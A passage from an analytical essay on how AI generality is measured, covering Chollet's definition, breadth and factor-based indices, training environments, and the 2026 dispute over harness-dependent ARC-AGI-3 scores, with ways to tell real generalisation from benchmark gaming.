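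$$\text{priors} = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid I)}{H(S)}, \qquad \text{generalisation difficulty} = \frac{H(S \mid T, I)}{H(S)}.$$

Chollet's text describes generalisation difficulty as the fraction of the solution that *T* and *I* explain, but his formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained, which his argument requires. By this formula, the difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the training examples does the whole task.

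That simplest program can mislabel new cases. Suppose a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

Now imagine two systems that each learn a new card game and win 80% of their games. The first system's developers knew which game was coming and built in most of a good strategy. The second system started with little more than a general idea of how card games work. In these invented figures, the priors, the experience and the generalisation difficulty add up to the whole solution, which they needn't do in general:

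| | Prepared system | Unprepared system |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Priors | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The unprepared system's result is nine times as high, although the two play equally well and the unprepared one needed four times as much experience. Built-in knowledge lowers the prepared system's result in two ways, because it raises the priors and leaves less of the game to work out. Someone who only wants an opponent for this game has no reason to prefer either system, but someone who plans to change the rules every week should expect more from the unprepared one.

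Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, because no program can find the shortest program for every task. In practice, Chollet recommends choosing systems with similar prior knowledge, setting a skill level they can all reach, and comparing how much practice each needs to reach it.

For a language model, it is debatable what counts as the "system". If the system is the training procedure, the vast amount of training text is experience and the model is the product. If the system is the trained model, that text belongs to its priors, and its experience is whatever the user puts in the prompt. The same answers can give very different results depending on which definition is used.

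The definition also leaves out much of what people value in a capable system. For example, years of preparation may let a doctor recognise a disease at once, which patients value. Chollet would say that the doctor's skill is the product of intelligence, and he doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a later dialogue about his proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it.

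### Generality as breadth

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the notion of intelligence from evaluation altogether. They point out that models which lead on the ARC benchmarks don't necessarily lead on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. They propose measuring generality instead, which they define as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks:

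$$\text{generality}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\,[f_M(t)]$$

Here *f*(*t*) is the score of model *M* on task *t*, from 0 to 1, and *Q* describes how often each task comes up. This definition needs no theory of how the model works internally, and it suits a buyer, who can choose *Q* to match the work. But it doesn't account for preparation, so the switchboard would count as perfectly general if *Q* contained only the thousand types of question it can answer.

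A thought experiment in the paper has the same problem. Three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The engineer who aims for generality builds a robot that succeeds at all three, but it was trained on all three, so its success at polo shows the benefit of practising polo. Finding out which of these two robots is more general in Chollet's sense would require testing both on a sport neither has practised, such as tennis.

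Dhar and colleagues add that an average can hide important differences. One model might solve every easy task and no hard ones, while another with the same average fails unpredictably at both. They therefore plot the success rate *ψ* against difficulty *h* and define a second measure of generality from the spread of the curve:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

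where *h̄* is the average difficulty, weighted by success. Looking at the whole curve is a good idea, but this formula penalises models for solving harder tasks. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty *d* and nothing beyond it, *S*² comes to *d*³/12. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 4 therefore gets only an eighth of the generality of one that stops at difficulty 1.

They also offer a proof that testing on *n* tasks instead of one cuts the error in estimating a model's average performance by a factor of about √*n*. Testing on more tasks does help, for the same reason that asking more people improves a poll. But in the final bound, extra questions on the same task count as much as extra tasks. An evaluator who asks 10,000 questions on each of four tasks will get very precise scores on those four but still know little about a fifth.

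### One ability behind many scores

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor of general intelligence, *g*, explains the pattern. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that language models' abilities are interrelated too, though they ask in their title whether this indicates general intelligence or "achievement".

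Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses a similar idea to compare models that have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale of "general capability". Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from educational testing:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities from the scores alone and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on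 WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML.

These predictions can help expose a benchmark-specific fix. If a model predicted to get 25% on ARC-AGI gets 72%, while its other scores match the predictions, its developers have probably done something specific to ARC-AGI. But if they have prepared the model equally well for all 41 benchmarks, no score will stand out, and the index will be higher.

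The index doesn't prove that models have one general ability, either, because its formula assigns each model a single capability number from the outset. The correlations that make such a number useful could have another cause. Suppose a company adds training data on law, chess and programming every year, and training in one subject never helps with another. Later models would still beat earlier ones at all three, and the scores would correlate strongly. Dhar and colleagues point out that, in both people and models, correlations can also arise because different tasks have overlapping demands. A better way to look for a general ability is to train a model on one subject and test it on the others.

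### General capability as a collection of services

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler doubted that general capability would have to belong to a single system. He expected developers to build AI services for particular tasks, such as translating a text or designing a part, and to automate more and more of that work. The collection of services would become general because one of them would be developing new services for unfamiliar tasks.

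That ability to expand distinguishes Drexler's collection from the switchboard, which depends on its supplier for any new tools. It also makes his view similar to Chollet's, which distinguishes the part of a system that learns from the "skill programs" it produces. By Chollet's standard, the collection could be general even if its translation service were entirely specialised, as long as the service that builds other services handled unfamiliar tasks efficiently. How general the collection is would then depend on how much people still have to do to build new services, including deciding when one is needed.

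### Whether narrow fixes add up

AI companies now build many of their models' skills by hand. They train models in "environments", which are automatically graded practice tasks, each designed to teach a skill such as using a web browser or proving a theorem. Training in enough environments might produce general capability, or it might produce only a long list of separate skills.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), one of OpenAI's first researchers, explains why he had lost trust in benchmarks. He argues that nearly every benchmark has answers that a computer can check, and that any task like this can become a training environment. Developers therefore build environments close to the benchmarks, and models become very good at those tasks while remaining surprisingly bad at others. "Training on the test set is a new art form", he writes. *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes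 on his views, includes an older case in which GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes most of the improvement to someone at OpenAI having added a lot of chess data, rather than to the model being larger.

But Karpathy also reports in his essay that models trained on mathematics and programming puzzles learned, without being shown how, to break problems into steps and to go back when an approach failed. Those habits are useful well beyond puzzles. *AI in 2025* is probably right that the year's apparent progress was a mixture of real general improvement, contamination and benchmark targeting, in unknown proportions.

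Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar diagnosis in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suspected that researchers take inspiration from benchmarks when they choose training environments, perhaps without meaning to. Combined with poor generalisation, this could explain why a model does brilliantly on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduces a second one and later brings back the first. Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models were like the first, but more extreme.

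Like the two card-playing systems, these students have similar scores but unequal preparation. The comparison shows why a score means less after heavy practice. It doesn't show that practice did harm, because the second student was more talented to begin with. If that student practised for another 9,900 hours, they would presumably still be talented. Training on thousands of environments may likewise make a model's scores harder to interpret without making the model less general.

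AI companies were paying for environments that teach models to use Excel and web browsers. Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that this would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job, as people do, and that human-level AI was not close if they couldn't.

Patel's best example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that one could easily train a model for that. Patel agreed, but thought the reply missed the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and next week the biologist will have some other small task. People are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training program for every part of their job.

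The macrophage example is stronger than the argument about Excel. It could make sense for a company to teach a model Excel now even if it expects models to learn on the job in two years, since it can sell the skill in the meantime. As Patel concedes, it also makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, so that a million copies don't each have to learn them. Identifying macrophages on one laboratory's slides is too rare a task to justify teaching it during training.

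So the case for accumulation depends on how much of people's work is common. Suppose requests to AI systems fall into a million types, and that the second most common type comes up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. If a company trains its model on the most common types and nothing carries over to the rest, it covers this much:

| Types covered | Share of requests |
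|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |

A thousand fixes cover half of all requests, which would be enough for a useful product. Each tenfold increase in fixes then adds another 16 percentage points. Even with 100,000 types covered, someone with a hundred such requests a day would make about 16 of a type the model hadn't been trained on. That may be good enough for an assistant, but not for replacing the biologist.

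Transfer would change these figures a great deal. If training on one type of request also covered nine others that were about as common, a thousand fixes would cover as much as ten thousand do without transfer. There is some evidence that varied training helps in this way. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, training in 18 harnesses helped a model in an unfamiliar one about three times as much as training in a single harness. But moving to a new harness is a smaller jump than moving from law to chess. And when Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on just one kind of letter question, it got worse at most of the other kinds.

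New fixes can also damage old ones. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, discussed the problem with Patel in September 2026. According to 张's Chinese report of the discussion, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill said that when developers keep updating a model for a single business, it starts to lose general abilities it had learned earlier after hundreds of small updates with some common training methods. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the model less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. If so, a company can't simply keep adding a fix for each laboratory's slides to the same model.

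O'Neill also suggested that smooth progress can hide sudden jumps. A model's pass rate on a single task may jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of such tasks rises steadily. A steadily rising index would therefore be expected from either a general ability that keeps improving or many separate skills that arrive one after another.

One way to tell whether a model is becoming more general or only accumulating skills would be to measure how much training each new skill needs. If the hundredth skill takes as many examples as the first, the model is only accumulating skills. If it takes a tenth as many, learning the first 99 has made the model better at learning new ones, and it is becoming more general in Chollet's sense. Developers who build training environments could run this test, provided that the hundredth skill is no easier than the first and no closer to what the model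 knew before this training.

Patel has since changed his forecast, but he still maintains that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. In December 2025 he expected true human-level AI within a decade or two. He also found it very implausible that an automated AI researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build a system that had it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, which discusses AI systems that help to build their successors, Patel (2026) now expects superintelligence by 2030.

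The two views are compatible if AI research is an unusual narrow skill. A model that was good at little else could still help to invent a better learner, much as one service in Drexler's collection builds the others. But somebody would have to decide what to build. In the September discussion, John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all computer-based intellectual work within three or four years. He thought the last part of the job left to those experts would be working out what people want.

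## The ARC-AGI-3 games and the dispute over harnesses

Chollet's warning that developers can make a system skilled at any known task also applies to his own puzzles. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC benchmarks and has had to replace them as AI systems got better at solving them. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games that come without instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, which started an argument about how much weight to give the higher score.

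### What happened to the first two versions

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and language models did badly at these puzzles for years.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and a configuration with far more computing power scored 87.5%. ARC Prize doesn't publish the puzzles in this set, but has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize called the result an important step in adapting to novel tasks, and disclosed that OpenAI had trained the system on the benchmark's public training puzzles. This was a legitimate use of those puzzles, but it left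 unclear how much of the gain came from practice with the format.

ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, with each colour represented as a digit. The prompt didn't name the benchmark or explain which digit stood for which colour, yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC's colour code. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, takes this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

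The foundation also describes how a developer could exploit that. A model invents new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles would be meaningfully new, even if none had leaked. The foundation believes something like this happened with both benchmarks, intentionally or not. The colour code alone doesn't show that, because a model could have learned it from ordinary web pages about ARC.

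Scores on ARC-AGI-2 have since risen sharply, as they did on its predecessor. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the foundation's annual contest scored above 85% on its private puzzles. The winner scored 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game doesn't explain what the keys do or what counts as winning. It waits for each action, so reflexes don't matter. In the game cd82, for example, the player has to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the goal is to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner.

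Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things fall and some objects pursue goals.

The games' designers also tried to make each game different from the others. They checked whether a single program, less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, could solve two games. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical version of Chollet's idea of measuring shared knowledge by program length.

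ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the contest. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them completed it. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that all ten testers completed the game r11l but only six of twelve completed tr87.

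### How the score works

The score rewards a player for finishing levels in few actions. For each completed level, it compares the player's number of actions, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the testers who completed that level on their first try:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

If the baseline is 10 actions and an AI system takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%. The formula limits the credit for beating the baseline so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15.

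| Result in a five-level game | Score |
|---|---|
| All five levels, in as many actions as the baseline | 100% |
| All five levels, in twice as many actions | 25% |
| Only the first three levels, in as many actions as the baseline | 40% |
| Only the first level, in as many actions as the baseline | 6.7% |

A low score can therefore mean that a system got stuck early or that it finished everything inefficiently. The 1% in the foundation's example is also slightly misleading, because ARC Prize stops official runs at five times the median human number of actions to save money. The system in the example would have been stopped after about 50 actions and scored zero for the level.

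The foundation chose to count only actions in the game because this allows a direct comparison with people and penalises blind trial and error. But it also means that a system can reason for hours, or try thousands of moves in its own simulation, without penalty before it acts.

### Two kinds of overfitting

ARC Prize wants its official scores to measure how well a model handles games that nobody prepared it for, which Chollet calls developer-aware generalisation. It therefore tries to exclude two kinds of preparation.

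Task-specific overfitting means preparing a system for particular games and then testing it on those same games. The extreme case is a program that replays a person's winning moves. ARC Prize released such a program, and it scores 100% on the public set. For this reason, the official leaderboard never includes scores on the public games.

Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar synthetic games, or build a harness that contains strategies for this type of game. The system might then do well on ARC games it had never seen without being any better at anything else. Keeping games secret therefore protects well against task-specific overfitting but only weakly against domain-specific overfitting.

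At the launch in March 2026, the foundation therefore banned special harnesses from the official leaderboard. Every model plays without tools and gets the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should win. The foundation described this as testing without a harness, but software still has to pass pictures to the model and moves back to the game, and the foundation now calls that software the standard harness.

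### The evidence for the ban

ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier moves. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of tr87 without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

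The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the models can read the grids well enough, since they can solve such games with a good strategy. The result on tr87 supports this, at least for that game. The foundation also concludes that a specially engineered harness does well on games its builders have seen, but that this success doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

The example doesn't support that second conclusion very well. The researchers had not been given tr87 as one of their three games, so the 97.1% was itself a success on an unseen game. The two results show that the harness transferred to some games and not to others.

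Its overall transfer may have been considerable. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a list of mostly self-reported results, includes an agent by the Duke team that scored 50.2% on the 25 public games. Even if it got a perfect score on the three games the team had started from, its average on the other 22 must have been at least

$$\frac{25 \times 50.2 - 3 \times 100}{22} \approx 43\%.$$

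The team may have improved the agent after seeing more games, so this is not a clean measurement. But the result makes the Duke harness look more like a fairly general aid than a fix for three games.

A better argument for the ban is that a harness can contain any amount of human work. It can be anything from a Python interpreter to a recording of someone's winning moves, with no obvious point in between at which the model stops playing the game itself. A score with an unrestricted harness would partly measure its builders' effort.

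### From March to July

The disputed scores of 2026 come from two sets of games and several harnesses:

| Month | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
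| July | Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Public | Schema | 98.98% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |

The best score at launch was 0.50%. A system could score about that much by efficiently clearing the tutorial level in four of the 55 games and nothing else.

The next models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that they scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively on the semi-private set. In the 160 recorded games it analyzed, the models often identified what a key did but failed to work out why that mattered. They also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 switched between theories based on Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on one. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions using the false theory that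 a click teleported its character, and kept using it on the second level, where it no longer worked.

### Two memory settings

OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, since the model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. The company examined the model's attempts, and *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the harness.

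OpenAI's models write private reasoning before each visible reply, and the standard harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 grids. The sixth level of the game vc33 takes people about 50 actions, so on a level that long the model would no longer have seen its first moves by the time it finished.

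OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, and the model continues from that. Together, the two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. OpenAI didn't give separate scores for each setting. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games.

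Sol could have written its theory of the game in its replies, since the standard prompt tells the model that its whole reply will be carried over to the next turn. Failing to do so despite that information is a real weakness. But human testers didn't have to take notes, since people remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so training does little to teach them to copy it into their replies. The standard harness therefore gives every model the same interface but doesn't disadvantage them all equally, much as Pi's unfamiliar edit format seems to have hurt some Claude models more than others.

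OpenAI's finding also raises doubts about the diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that lost its reasoning after every move could easily switch from guessing that the game was Tetris to guessing Frogger and then Pong. But lost reasoning doesn't explain the result for Opus 4.7, which failed because it kept acting on a wrong idea.

### Schema and the public games

In the same month, Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, presented Schema, a harness in which the model decides which parts of the picture are objects, writes the rules of the game as a program, and checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far. The model then plans its moves inside the program, which suits the scoring because moves tried there are not counted.

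Schema's self-reported scores were 98.98% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 then played that game, and the researchers kept the higher score. The researchers used the same rule for Sol, which made its second attempts at a higher reasoning effort.

Such a rule can raise a score without any improvement in play. Suppose a system is equally likely to score 60% or 100% each time it plays a game. Its average over single attempts is 80%. If it replays once every game on which it scored 60% and keeps the better result, its average rises to 90%.

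By the end of July, the community leaderboard listed three systems besides Schema that scored 99% or more on the public games, one of which cost only $400 to run. Like Schema, at least two of them had the model represent the game as a program. Anyone could study the 25 public games by then, so these results can't rule out task-specific overfitting. But they do show that July's leading models could play this kind of game very well when prompted to write their theories as code and test them.

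A harness with the same basic tools but less direction did much worse. ARC Prize's own adaptation of OpenClaw, which had memory and could run code, scored 5.2% in May. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a harness of the same name that stores memories and rewrites its own prompt during play. It first played Pokémon games, without tools hand-made for them, and scored 20.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in June. But these systems came a month or two before the best ones, and models were improving quickly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness.

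### Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's two memory settings, which the other two models had not used.

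ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses on the semi-private games. The provider adapter, as ARC Prize calls it, is a harness that uses a company's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
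| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra scored 18 points lower at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning at all. Each score comes from a single run, but the gap is large enough to need some explanation. With reasoning off, the model has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that thinking may move into private messages, which the harness discards. This is only a guess based on OpenAI's account of Sol.

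With reasoning off, the adapter's advantage is 61.5 points. The model should then have little or no private reasoning to retain, so most of this gain presumably came from compaction or another difference in how the adapter handles a long game.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

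### Whether the harness made the score

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%, which TNW had also made in its launch coverage, was unfair because the two models were run in different harnesses. The article points out that Astra with no reasoning in OpenAI's adapter beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. It instead compares 62.7% with 7.8%, which it calls an enormous jump.

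TNW is right about the comparison, but its headline goes too far. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, intenex, quoted an estimate by OpenAI that Sol would have scored about 30% with the same memory settings. This allows a rough comparison of both models in both harnesses:

| | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

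Switching from Sol to Astra added about 55 points in one harness and about 70 in the other. Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The 99.9% therefore depended on both the model and the harness. The estimate is OpenAI's own, but it is consistent with the 38.3% that Sol scored with these settings on the public games.

OpenAI maintains that the settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and this seems right. They contain no strategies for games, any programmer can turn them on, and people who use ChatGPT or Codex already have them. They are not domain-specific overfitting by ARC Prize's own definition. OpenAI did choose them after seeing its model do badly on this benchmark, so it could have picked whatever worked. But two switches that the system also uses everywhere else give OpenAI little room to tune it to the benchmark.

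TNW reports that one of the more aggressive harnesses, built by Nvidia, took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. If Opus 5 can do that, a near-perfect score doesn't identify the best model unless the models being compared use the same harness.

ARC Prize responded to the dispute by publishing both scores. It regards the standard harness as a test of how models compare when each must decide what to write down, and still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter shows how well a model does with the memory its developer designed for it. Publishing both scores is a retreat from ARC Prize's March plan to allow no special harnesses on the official leaderboard. The change is sensible because a buyer will use the model with its memory on, while someone comparing companies needs an interface that no company designed.

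Even so, the standard score partly measures note-taking. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than those of other models. In one game, Astra used one short line of its own notation to record a plan to extend one mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first again. Some of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% may therefore reflect better notes rather than a better understanding of the games, though writing a compact and correct note about a game requires understanding it.

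The distinction may not last. The foundation itself expects companies to build good ideas from harnesses into their products, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. Once a company handles memory on its own servers, a tester can no longer switch it off. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the adapter by December, so the adapter score could no longer show improvement.

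### The tools Astra wrote for itself

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. PRO-LONG keeps the history of a game in an external log, and the model retrieves only the parts it needs. According to Strands Agents, which used this research in its own harness, this method used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens than specialised harnesses such as Schema and achieved similar scores.

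Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the game, searched for a solution and planned moves. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra began with a program that found a path through the maze. It then added one that covered the rules of combat, one that predicted the patrols' movements and one that compared predictions with what happened.

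A designer supplied the code interpreter and the log, but Astra decided what to build. This is very different from the switchboard, whose supplier has to add each specialist. Astra also did more than a model that writes a textbook program for the Tower of Hanoi, because it had to discover the rules before it could program them. The fourth tool is especially good evidence that it did, since a system that only guessed at the rules would have had no use for it.

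ARC Prize warns against comparing these runs with its human tests, in which people had no interpreter or scratch pad. It treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. That caution matters less for judging whether Astra can build what an unfamiliar task requires.

### What a closed system hides

OpenAI's footnote about the two settings covers the harness but not the training, and ARC Prize's analysis of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained it on similar games. This is the most important gap in the evidence because the foundation counts training on similar tasks as domain-specific overfitting, and believes that companies did this, knowingly or not, for both earlier versions of the benchmark.

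Outsiders can't settle the matter by testing Astra through its API, because they see its inputs and outputs but not its training data. The foundation also acknowledged in March that a model might use tools on the company's servers without anyone outside knowing. The *Official Testing Policy* states that ARC Prize doesn't enable code execution by default, but this setting controls only what the tester requests.

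One check for overfitting in the policy is to watch the gap between a model's scores on the public and semi-private games. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private games may have leaked. But the check requires knowing which set is harder, and the foundation contradicts itself on this. Its original paper describes the public games as materially easier, while the policy describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness. That gap is normal if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, it is a reason to suspect preparation for them.

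Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Contest entries have to run offline, and the foundation reserves its fully private games for them. ARC Prize reported that the team had led an earlier round with a small open model that played by writing and running Python, much like the Duke harness. The entrants knew what kind of game was coming and built their systems for it, so their success on unseen games shows how much deliberate preparation can achieve within a domain. A high score on secret games therefore can't rule out domain-specific preparation by OpenAI.

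Astra's other results give mixed evidence on whether OpenAI prepared it only for ARC-AGI-3. If it did, one would expect that score to rise much more than the rest. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, hardly above Sol's 60.9. But OpenAI reports large gains on other benchmarks, such as from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science and from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. These gains make it unlikely that Astra improved only at grid games, but they don't show how much of its ARC score came from practice with such games.

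Marcus thought Astra looked like a genuine advance but didn't know how robust it was. He expected it to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended ones. He also complained that enthusiasts but not sceptics had been given early access, and that he could say less about where the system would fail without knowing how it works.

ARC Prize agrees with much of this. It sees Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that it is AGI, and it warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, even if the player has to discover them, while many jobs have neither. Marcus suggested trying Astra on ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI system had yet succeeded at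 any of them.

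## Tests that separate generalisation from benchmark gaming

Most methods for telling generalisation from benchmark gaming involve changing the questions and seeing how the score changes, which outsiders can do even though they can't inspect a company's training data. Each method detects some kinds of preparation and misses others.

### Reading a gain at four distances

Suppose a developer changes a model, and its score on a public letter-counting benchmark rises by 30 points. An evaluator then gives the old and new versions three more sets of questions. All the figures are invented:

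| Questions | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public benchmark | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| New letter-counting questions | 50% | 74% | 24 points |
| Related tasks, such as finding a letter's position | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Tasks elsewhere, such as chess | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Six of the 30 points gained disappear on new questions, so they presumably came from memorised items or quirks of the published set. The other 24 are a real improvement at counting letters. Scores on related tasks rise by only a fifth of the original gain, and scores on more distant tasks don't rise at all. The model has learned to count letters and perhaps a little about spelling, but it is no more capable in general.

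Whether this counts as benchmark gaming depends partly on how the developer describes it. The developer could fairly say that 24 of the 30 points reflect better letter counting, but not that any of them reflect better reasoning.

Detecting a small gain takes many questions. With 200 questions per set and scores near 50%, chance alone can shift the measured gain by about 10 points in either direction, so the 6-point gain on related tasks may not be a real improvement. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 5,000 questions per set, or fewer if both versions answer the same ones. Gains on different tests also aren't directly comparable, because six points may be harder to gain on one test than on another.

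### Secret questions

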